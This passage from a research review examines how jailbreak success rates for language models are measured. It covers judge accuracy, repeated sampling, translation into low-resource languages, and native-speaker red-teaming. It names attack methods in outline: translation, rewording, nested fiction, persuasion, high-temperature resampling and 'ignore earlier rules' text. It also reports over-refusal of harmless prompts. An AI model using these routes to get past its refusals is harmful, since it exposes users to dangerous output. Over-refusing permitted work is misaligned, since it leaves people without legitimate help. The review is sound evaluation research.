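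Removing bad questions would not make rates for different subjects comparable, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty across subjects. A list might contain easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. The comparison would make sense if both sets were random samples of what users ask. The rankings of "most vulnerable" scenarios in the studies of community jailbreak prompts have the same weakness, in addition to the problem of their high baselines.

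### Scoring how useful an answer is

StrongREJECT is the name of both the list and a judge. The judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer, decides whether the model refused, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. Souly and colleagues rescale the two ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, then calculate

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

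where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model doesn't refuse, and the judge gives its answer 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is 0.375. A judge that only looked for refusals would have given this answer full marks. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore disclaimers in most cases and to treat an answer with no specific, helpful information as a refusal.

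An average StrongREJECT score differs from an ASR. An average of 0.375 could mean that every answer was as weak as the one in the example, or that three answers in eight were perfect and the rest were refusals.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues collected answers to 60 of their questions, using 17 jailbreak methods that included translation into low-resource languages. Few methods worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so the researchers added Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 answers, as many as a $2,500 budget allowed. The researchers took the median rating for each answer, rescaled it to 0–1 and compared it with the scores from nine automated judges.

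| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Average size of error | Correlation with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.29 |
| PICT (model asked about harmful content) | +0.232 | 0.291 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Judge (harm rating) | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge (rating of policy violations) | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
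| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o-mini with the instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases did worst. The published error rates imply that people gave about three quarters of the answers the lowest rating, and that the phrase search counted roughly 65% of these harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. The search's ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo was somewhat negatively correlated with people's ranking.

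OpenAI's moderation filter missed most of the harm, even though its average error was smaller than that of PAIR's judge. On answers that people rated above the minimum, the filter's average error was 0.761. Its overall error was low because most of the answers were harmless, and a judge that called every answer harmless would also have had a low error.

Souly and colleagues designed the judge that did best in their comparison, which is a reason for some caution. But the HarmBench classifier, which another group developed, did almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on one team's idea of a good judge.

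Later comparisons show that judges can overcount or undercount successful jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. The HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the successes, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not successes, so it overstated the total by about 17%. Three general chat models undercounted. They found only 6% to 65% of the successes, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were real successes. If the true ASR were 50%, a judge that found only 6% of the successes would report less than 4%.

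In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), on the other hand, the judge gave an average success rate of 47.7%, while people found 30.1%. It counted 212 refusals as successes and made the reverse mistake only 10 times. Researchers can't simply discount an unchecked judge's results on the assumption that they are too high.

### Whether jailbreaks make a model less able

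Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks caused many of the empty answers. When they tried 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, most scored far below what their inventors had reported. Only two methods averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. An attacker who tried them all and kept the best answer to each question would still have averaged at least 0.95 on every model. A low score could mean that a model refused or that it answered badly, so they designed two experiments to measure a model's ability separately from its willingness to answer.

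In one experiment, the researchers sent the 313 forbidden questions to Dolphin with each jailbreak method. Dolphin answers such questions even without a jailbreak, so a lower score should mean that the method had made its answers worse. In the other, they applied the methods to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o has no reason to refuse harmless questions, so a lower score should also reflect reduced ability.

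The methods that prevented the most refusals on the three ordinary models also tended to reduce Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy the most. Souly and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks generally make a model less capable, and that judges overrate these attacks by checking only whether the model was willing to answer.

The experiments measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, the method that had judged answers worst in the paper's own comparison. A jailbreak that makes a model produce nonsense removes the refusal phrases and lowers the model's ability, so it would fit the trend even if it did nothing to weaken refusals. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many jailbreaks damage answers, but weaker evidence that the methods best at overcoming refusals do the most damage. The two most effective methods in the larger test, which have a language model reword or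 argue for a request in ordinary English, produced plenty of useful answers.

### Three judges on translated requests

Nguyen and colleagues tested translation again in October 2026, using the same four low-resource languages as Yong and colleagues. They tried 50 AdvBench requests on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 150 combinations of request and model. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of the four languages.

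Three judges scored the same answers. The first searches for refusal phrases, and the second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows StrongREJECT's instructions and counts a score above 0.5 as a success, so the answer that scored 0.375 would fail. To pass, an answer needs ratings that add up to at least 7 out of 10.

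| Attack | Successes by refusal phrases | By trained classifier | By StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Rewording by another model, with feedback (PAIR) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Nested science-fiction story (DeepInception) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasive arguments (PAP) | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Plain English request | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Of the eight attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, translation ranked best under the phrase search and the classifier, and worst under the StrongREJECT criteria. To find out why, they read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had picked out for the classifier, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had apparently treated the request as a translation task. These answers contain no refusal and nothing harmful, and Yong and colleagues would have classed them as unclear.

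By the StrongREJECT criteria, translation even did worse than plain English, with 4 successes compared with 12. All 12 successes in English came from Vicuna, which gave only three useful answers to the translated requests. This makes sense if Vicuna can barely read the four languages. If so, the result is weak evidence about GPT-4, which gave on-topic answers to many of the Zulu requests.

The study also used only 50 requests and one run, and nobody checked Qwen3-30B's judgements against people's. Souly and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, and another model given the same instructions may not have the same accuracy. Qwen3-30B also helped write or refine the prompts for PAP and PAIR, so it wasn't an independent judge of them. The story attack scored 0 with the classifier and 56 with Qwen3-30B, so neither judge is consistently stricter than the other. Without human labels, we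 can't tell which was more accurate.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, although the model is no weaker on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as successes. After 100 attempts per request, the judge would report at least one success for about 63% of the requests.

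Both effects probably appear in Nguyen and colleagues' test, which sent plain requests 100 times each to Llama 2-7B. Qwen3-30B counted at least one success for half of the requests, the classifier for 80%, and the phrase search for all of them. One of the researchers read the answers and found at least one success for about 42%. This check was informal, but it suggests that repetition does get past Llama 2's refusals and that the weaker judges roughly doubled the share of requests that appeared to succeed.

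The number of attempts can also decide which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests and the science-fiction story on 32%. But the rewording attack could use up to 25 answers per request, and the story had only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers per request, the story's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. Part of that fall may be because they also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one.

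Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in an earlier paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for the well-known search for strings that defeat refusals. The new method was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

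They then repeated the new method's experiment on Llama 2 13B, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. An average of 20% can mean that 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repetition adds nothing. It can also mean that every request succeeds 20% of the time, in which case practically all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second pattern, so the single-answer ASR couldn't be used to predict what a persistent user would get.

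Chouldechova and colleagues propose that any new jailbreak should have to beat a baseline of asking the same question repeatedly. When they sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% of the questions got at least one success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The proposal is sound, but 83% is probably too high, because many of the 160 questions are harmless and text becomes less coherent at high temperatures. Chouldechova and colleagues' judge was also the classifier that later accepted 94 of Nguyen and colleagues' 150 translation attacks.

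### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as a success, which requests an attacker would make, and what the attacker can do, including how many times they can try. They hold that rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

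The comparison of 392 answers with one fails on coherence, and a perfect judge wouldn't fix it. The questions about dating apps fail on validity, because they don't represent the forbidden requests that the test claims to cover. A judge that makes mistakes is also a problem of validity, and its effect is easy to calculate:

measured ASR = (share of successes detected × true ASR) + (share of failures wrongly passed × (1 − true ASR))

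Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, it detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The first model appears considerably safer, even though the two are equally safe. A researcher who knew these four rates could calculate the true 50% from the measured rates, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

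In one reported test, a judge based on fixed rules gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%, reversing their order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that do well on ordinary answers can become unreliable on answers to attacks, or on models that nobody checked them on.

The argument applies only to rates. A tester who wants to know whether a model can fail at all needs one confirmed example, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming for that purpose.

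### How well model judges read low-resource languages

The same formula applies to languages. If a judge makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English, it could create a false gap between the two languages' scores or hide a real one. Researchers often don't check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual work. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with people or reference answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of these used the judge on low-resource languages.

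The studies that did check found weaker agreement in those languages. One found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. But most of the 33 papers concern tasks such as summarizing or translating, and only four concern safety.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harmful requests in African languages, provides more direct evidence. Three native speakers labeled each of 1,500 answers from five models as a refusal, a success or a deflection, meaning an answer that misses the point. The researchers compared the majority label with the labels from three model judges.

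| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| All six | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

Even the best judge disagreed with the native speakers on three answers in ten. The native speakers labelled 63% of the Amharic answers as deflections, so a judge that called every Amharic answer a deflection would have done about as well as any of the three. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the script is the reason for the poor Amharic results, since Amharic has more resources than several of the other languages but is the only one of the six not written in Latin letters.

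Agreement also depended on which model had written the answers. In Igbo, GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 72% of GPT-5.2's answers but only 45% of GPT-4o's. Each figure comes from about 50 answers, but the gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 would therefore be unreliable for comparing the two models in Igbo, even if its average accuracy were acceptable.

*SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, used a similar set of three labels in English, German and Italian and found 85% agreement between the judge and people. Having three labels instead of two therefore can't fully explain the low figures for the African languages.

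Judges seem to do better in the large South Asian languages. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge and native speakers labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) used four labels, including refusals and ambiguous answers, and found a lower average kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o in South Asian languages. Some inconsistency remains even in Hindi. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that rated an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning.

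Agreement between two model judges is easier to measure, but it proves less, because both can misread an answer in the same way. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same answers from a small Llama model to the MultiJail requests. In Swahili, GPT-4o counted 129 answers as unsafe and Claude Haiku counted 133. But GPT-4o called 94 answers invalid and Claude Haiku only 71, mostly because Claude Haiku classed more of them as safe. If invalid answers stay in the total, the ASR is about 42% with either judge. If they are left out, it is 59% with GPT-4o and 55% with Claude Haiku.

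To avoid the language problem, many testers, including Deng and colleagues, translate answers into English before judging them. This may not help, because Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o judged answers more accurately in the original language than in translation.

Alternatively, native speakers could check a sample in every language. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 for each answer a person evaluated. At that price, three labels for each of their 1,500 answers would cost $900.

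## Tests written, corrected or run by native speakers

Besides judging the chatbot's answers, native speakers can correct a machine translation, replace details that make no sense locally, write requests that no English list contains, or talk to the chatbot themselves.

### Translating, adapting or writing new requests

Suppose an English list contains a request for a scam email that appears to come from the American tax office. A plain Swahili translation would keep the American tax office, while an adapted version might name the Tanzanian one. Someone writing new requests for Tanzania might ask about mobile payment fraud rather than a scam email.

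Translation costs the least and makes languages easiest to compare, because each gets the same requests. If a model refuses in English and answers in Swahili, the likely cause is the language or the quality of the translation. But a translated list covers only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes this criticism of MultiJail and XSafety, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that XSafety's translated sentences may not represent harm in the other cultures.

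Adaptation, also known as localisation or transcreation, keeps the harmful aim but changes the names, places, idioms and circumstances. It takes more work because the writer has to know the culture as well as the language. It also weakens the comparison with English, since a model might react to the new details rather than the language.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) presents LoDNA, a dataset of requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The requests come from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output, then rewrote each corrected translation to suit local usage and checked one another's work. LoDNA keeps both the literal and the localised version of each request, so a tester can change the language first and the cultural setting second. The native speakers were co-authors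 of the paper, which would be hard to arrange for dozens of languages.

Having native speakers write new requests is the most realistic method, and it can find harms that no translated list would include. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. An English-speaking test writer would probably not know these products exist.

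New requests are also the most expensive to produce, and they have no English baseline. A tester could translate them into English, but a request about a product sold only in northern Nigeria may be as unnatural in English as one about the American tax office is in Swahili. Labelling requests as global or local partly solves this problem, since the global ones should be easier to compare across languages. According to *XL-SafetyBench*, the Aya Red-teaming dataset has these labels on its harmful prompts, which were written directly in eight languages.

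### How LinguaSafe mixes the three methods

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines all three methods in one test of about 45,000 items in 12 languages. Only two of the languages, Bengali and Malay, are low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. The others range from English and Chinese to Hungarian and Serbian.

Most of the new items are existing text that the researchers took from web collections, forums and social media. They also asked native speakers and language experts to find more, especially text with harms specific to one culture. They then used two automatic safety classifiers to pick out the harmful material. This saves a lot of reading, but classifiers are most likely to miss the local insults and coded expressions that make native material worth collecting.

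Google Translate or a language model first translated the adapted items. A model then checked for errors and rewrote the poor translations, and native or near-native speakers reviewed the results. To measure the improvement, the researchers inspected a random sample of 500 items in Bengali and Malay. Unassisted translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full process, the error rates were 12% and 3%. Errors included foreign date formats, currencies and names, so some of the original errors might be acceptable in a literal translation.

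The instructions to reviewers included an unusual rule that an adapted item could be more harmful than the English original but never less. This prevents translators from softening offensive text, a common problem, but it also means that the requests aren't equally severe across languages. A more blatant request may be easier for a model to recognize and refuse, which would make the model look safer in the adapted languages.

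LinguaSafe's main result is a vulnerability score, not an ASR. Half of it comes from a multiple-choice test in which the model picks out unsafe prompts, and the other half from its answers to the prompts themselves. Higher scores are worse. The table gives four of the nine models, all from 2024.

| Model | English | Thai | Hungarian | Malay | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
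| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 23.4 |

Eight of the nine models did better in English than their average across languages, but English was the best language for only four. GPT-4o did worse in Hungarian, a medium-resource language, than in Malay or Bengali. Ning and colleagues conclude that safety depends on cultural and linguistic context as well as on the amount of training data.

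That may be right, but the scores can't establish it. The Hungarian items differ from the Bengali ones, so GPT-4o may have been given harder questions in Hungarian. The researchers report scores by language and subject, but not by whether an item was translated, adapted or new. With that breakdown, the translated items could have been used to compare performance across languages.

Unlike most refusal tests, LinguaSafe includes harmless prompts that look risky, and a model that refuses them gets a higher oversensitivity rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had very low vulnerability scores in Arabic and Thai, but high oversensitivity rates in the same languages. It was apparently refusing more prompts of all kinds, so its low vulnerability scores are not evidence that it was better at recognizing harm.

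### Marx and Dunaiski's tests in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers both correct the requests and hold the conversations. Their May 2026 study covers Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. They tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results were already out of date when the paper appeared.

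The researchers used Google Translate to translate single requests from MultiJail and conversations from a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks. To find the good translations, they translated everything back into English and compared it with the original using three automatic scores. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, METEOR also counts synonyms, and BERTScore compares meaning. A translation passed only if all three scores were more than one standard deviation above the average for its language.

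Only 47 single requests (about 15% of the originals) and 55 conversations (about 10%) remained. The filter probably favoured simple wording, which changes least over two translations. It also applied a different standard to each language. The average BLEU score for Afrikaans was 0.67, while the thresholds for the other three languages were between 0.60 and 0.64. A translation could therefore count as one of the best in isiXhosa with a score below the Afrikaans average.

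The single translated requests mostly failed. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded a 10% success rate in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English.

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates to better safeguards since 2023, but the 83.49% they cite for Kiswahili includes the effect of a jailbreak prompt. The rates should be compared with the 7.94% that Deng and colleagues found for translation alone, but the sample is too small for that comparison. DeepSeek-V3 had six successes among 47 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 25%, a range that includes 7.94%.

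The conversations succeeded much more often. In the scripted version of the test, a program sent the translated messages one at a time, regardless of the model's replies. In the other version, native speakers took over the conversation. The researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it produced information that could cause harm.

| Language | Scripted, lowest and highest model | Scripted, mean | Native speakers, mean | Native speakers, lowest and highest person |
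|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7%–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79.5%–93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0%–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7%–91.0% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8%–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% | one person |
| isiZulu | 21.8%–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2%–78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8%–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7%–74.1% |

The scripted conversations worked best in English, so they exploited a general weakness in how the models handled conversations. The lower success rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa are not good evidence of stronger refusals, because the models also gave more irrelevant or meaningless answers in those languages.

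The two tests used different requests, and the collection of conversations contains only jailbreaks that had already succeeded against some model. The results therefore don't show that a conversation is several times as effective as a single message. A fair comparison would also send the aim of each conversation as a single message.

### What the native speakers changed

Thirteen people took part in the second version of the test, three for each language except Kiswahili, which had one. Each corrected a machine-translated opening message and sent it to the model. They had the first five messages of the English conversation as a guide but could respond to the model's answers, up to ten messages. They ended the conversation when they judged an answer harmful.

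Marx and Dunaiski report that the mean success rate, including English, rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. However, the five rates for native speakers average 72.1%, and the paper's conclusion gives 77.1%. The 75.8% may be a rate over all the conversations, which would give more weight to languages with more of them, but they do not explain the figure. For the four African languages alone, the means in the table rise from 56.6% to 68.1%.

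The researchers take the increase as evidence that poor translation had made the attacks less successful. But the rate for English, which needed no translation, rose by 15.3 percentage points, more than for isiZulu or isiXhosa. Unlike the script, people could adapt to the model's answers. They also decided for themselves whether they had succeeded.

The means for the scripted version cover all seven models, but the native speakers tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Their tests left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally the most resistant of the seven, so some of the improvement would have appeared even if they had followed the script word for word.

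Success rates differed more between individual speakers than between the speakers' average and the script. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29.2% of conversations and another in 78.8%, and at least one speaker of isiZulu and one of isiXhosa did worse than the script. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the overall increase. Because a few people produced all the conversations, the significance test overstated the certainty if it treated each conversation as independent, as such tests normally do.

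An appendix to the paper breaks the results down by model and gives higher rates for some languages. Across the three models, these come to 74.1% for isiXhosa and 78.8% for isiZulu, exactly the rates of the most successful speaker of each language. The breakdown therefore probably leaves out the other speakers, in which case the isiXhosa figure covers only 27 conversations by one person and is not the overall result for the language.

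### Hate speech in Singapore's languages

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would produce hate speech in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English mixed with other languages), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its material comes from *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues), which used language models to translate and paraphrase hateful statements, then had native annotators refine them. The statements contain local slurs and refer to groups in Singapore, so they are closer to adaptations than to translations.

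The researchers gave six models three tasks. In the first, a model had to reply to someone who had made a hateful statement. In the second, it had to fill a blank in such a statement with one of 15 social groups or a neutral answer. In the third, it was asked to rewrite the statement as an engaging tweet, which it should refuse to do. The table gives the share of hateful tweets when the request contained no examples.

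| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10.2% | 17.6% | 23.3% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| SeaLLM v3 | 9.4% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |

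English had the lowest rate for every model, often by a wide margin. The Singlish results are the most surprising because Singlish shares most of its vocabulary with English. If the models had only learned to refuse in English, some of that training should have carried over to Singlish.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the test statements. The English ones appear to come from HateCheck, an older collection not written for Singapore. There are 2,563 statements in English, 2,314 in Singlish and 1,581 in Malay. The models may have recognized the well-known English slurs and missed the Singaporean ones. That would still be a weakness for users in Singapore, but it would reflect gaps in local knowledge as much as in language. Sending the models the Singaporean statements in standard English would help separate the effects of local knowledge and language.

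The task affected the results as much as the language did. GPT-4o mini gave hateful replies to fewer than 1% of statements in the first task in every language, but it wrote hateful tweets for 45% of the Tamil statements. In the second task, it chose a social group for 3.0% of the statements in English, 8.3% in Malay, 40.5% in Chinese and 72.8% in Tamil. Chinese has far more training data than Malay, so these results don't follow resource level closely.

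SeaLLM and SEA-LION, both made for Southeast Asian languages, were not reliably safer than the general models. In the first task, SEA-LION produced almost no hateful replies until the researchers added two hateful example dialogues to the prompt. Its rate of hateful replies then rose from 0.9% to 61.5% in Chinese and from 0.1% to 58.4% in Tamil, but only from 0.3% to 8.8% in English.

GPT-4o mini judged all the replies and tweets, including its own. Hu and colleagues compared a sample of its judgements with human ones and found them highly consistent. Even with a good overall match, the model could have made more errors in Tamil than in English, or judged its own answers more leniently.

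### IndicJR and harmless tasks counted as jailbreaks

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. The test has 45,216 prompts. When the models could answer freely, the jailbreak success rate was nearly 100% for every model.

Most of those prompts contain no forbidden request. The researchers surrounded harmless Wikipedia passages with attack text, such as a role play or an instruction to ignore earlier rules, and counted a successful jailbreak if the model did the harmless task without refusing. Doing the task doesn't necessarily break the developer's rules, so the rate is not comparable with an ASR for harmful requests. It shows how often the attack text alone didn't trigger a refusal, and many users would consider it correct not to refuse in those cases.

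In the larger part of the test, the models had to state in a fixed format whether they would refuse, comply or abstain. GPT-4o complied with 51% of the harmless tasks surrounded by attack text, and the Llama models with about 92%. Many models also refused more than half of the harmless tasks without attack text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reasonably conclude that the format was causing refusals. A test that requires such a format could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary conversation.

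Sarvam 1, a model made for Indian languages, had a reported success rate of 96%. But fewer than 20% of its answers followed the format, and the researchers counted malformed answers as abstentions. The 96% must therefore be a share of the well-formed answers only, which makes it weak evidence about the model as a whole.

Only 1,860 of the prompts, about 4%, are harmful requests, and these have no attack text. The researchers gave each one a unique marker and searched the answers for the marker or for words on a list of unsafe terms. They found matches in 39% of Sarvam 1's answers and in no more than 2% of any other model's. This part of the test is closer to an ordinary refusal test, but the search would miss harmful advice that used neither the marker nor a listed word.

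The researchers avoided model judges so that anyone could reproduce the scores, and their method can handle half a million answers. In a check of 600 answers, 50 per language, the automatic labels agreed moderately well with human labels (kappa = 0.68).

The prompts come from Wikipedia passages and from templates on three harmful subjects, although the paper describes them as written directly in each language. They are free of translation errors, but they aren't what a native speaker would naturally type. The test treats writing systems more realistically. Many South Asians write their languages in Latin letters or mix Latin and native scripts, so Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested all three forms. The average success rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in the mixture. They present the lower rates for the other two forms as fewer jailbreaks, but since the tasks were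 harmless, the drop could equally mean that the models understood less of the text or refused ordinary work more often.

### Singapore's regional red-teaming challenge

Governments have also organized tests with native speakers. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, ran a challenge with nine partner institutes in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the virtual part involved people from seven Asia-Pacific countries. They tested four models, SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and their regional language, looking for cultural stereotypes in everyday answers.

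The organizers began by defining the risks for each region, the first of four steps that IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* lists in its method. This lets local people decide what counts as a harmful stereotype. It also means that a Thai incident and a Korean one may not be equally serious.

Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports the two headline results, the share in its title and the finding that 86.1% of the incidents needed only one prompt. Both figures are shares of the incidents found, so they don't show how often attempts succeeded. If participants wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, 70% of the incidents would occur in those languages even if the models were equally biased in English. Comparing the languages would also require the number of failed attempts in each. The 86.1% figure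 excludes single prompts that produced no bias, but it does show that most of the bias participants found took no elaborate technique, which matters for ordinary users.

### Languages that still lack tests

Several tests have now been made for Asian languages. Lemofouet and colleagues, who selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records, list collections for Indonesian, Kazakh, South Asian languages and Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, one of these collections, by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, directly addresses the problem of machine-translated English. However, it tests the filters that block harmful content, not the chat models' refusals.

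African languages have far fewer safety tests. The review names only three collections: one that measures refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, one built around African safety policies, and one mainly about truthfulness. It misses some recent work, including TukaBench and a study by Marx and Dunaiski. With those and LoDNA included, researchers have tested safety in at least 11 African languages, out of well over a thousand. Most of the 11 have millions of speakers and are supported by Google Translate, so smaller languages remain almost entirely untested.

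The review lists no collection devoted to the indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific. Guarani, from South America, was one of the four low-resource languages in the 2023 test of GPT-4, but that test relied on machine translation. The review's search terms may have contributed to this gap, since they included "African languages" and the names of four African languages but none from the Americas. The review was also limited to studies published in English.

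Lemofouet and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), which covered nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing. New multilingual collections don't necessarily close this gap, because many add the same well-supported languages. Bengali is in MultiJail, XSafety, LinguaSafe and IndicJR, while Igala is in only one of the collections that the review describes.

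## Statistical and internal evidence on why refusals differ between languages

An attack success rate shows how often refusals fail in a language, but not why. The model may be weak in that language, the requests may be hard to recognize as harmful in any language, or a translator may have changed the meaning of some requests. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by fitting statistical models to large sets of answers and examining what happens inside open models as they process a request.

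### Separating the causes statistically

Zhang and colleagues sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most were smaller or faster versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran most of the models at four settings for randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent every request to each configuration ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers and rated between 2.3% and 28.1% of them unsafe, depending on the configuration.

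They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A student's chance of answering an exam question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both from many students' answers. Here the models are the students, the translated requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

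| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to give safe answers |
| δ | How much better or worse the model does in this language than θ suggests |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
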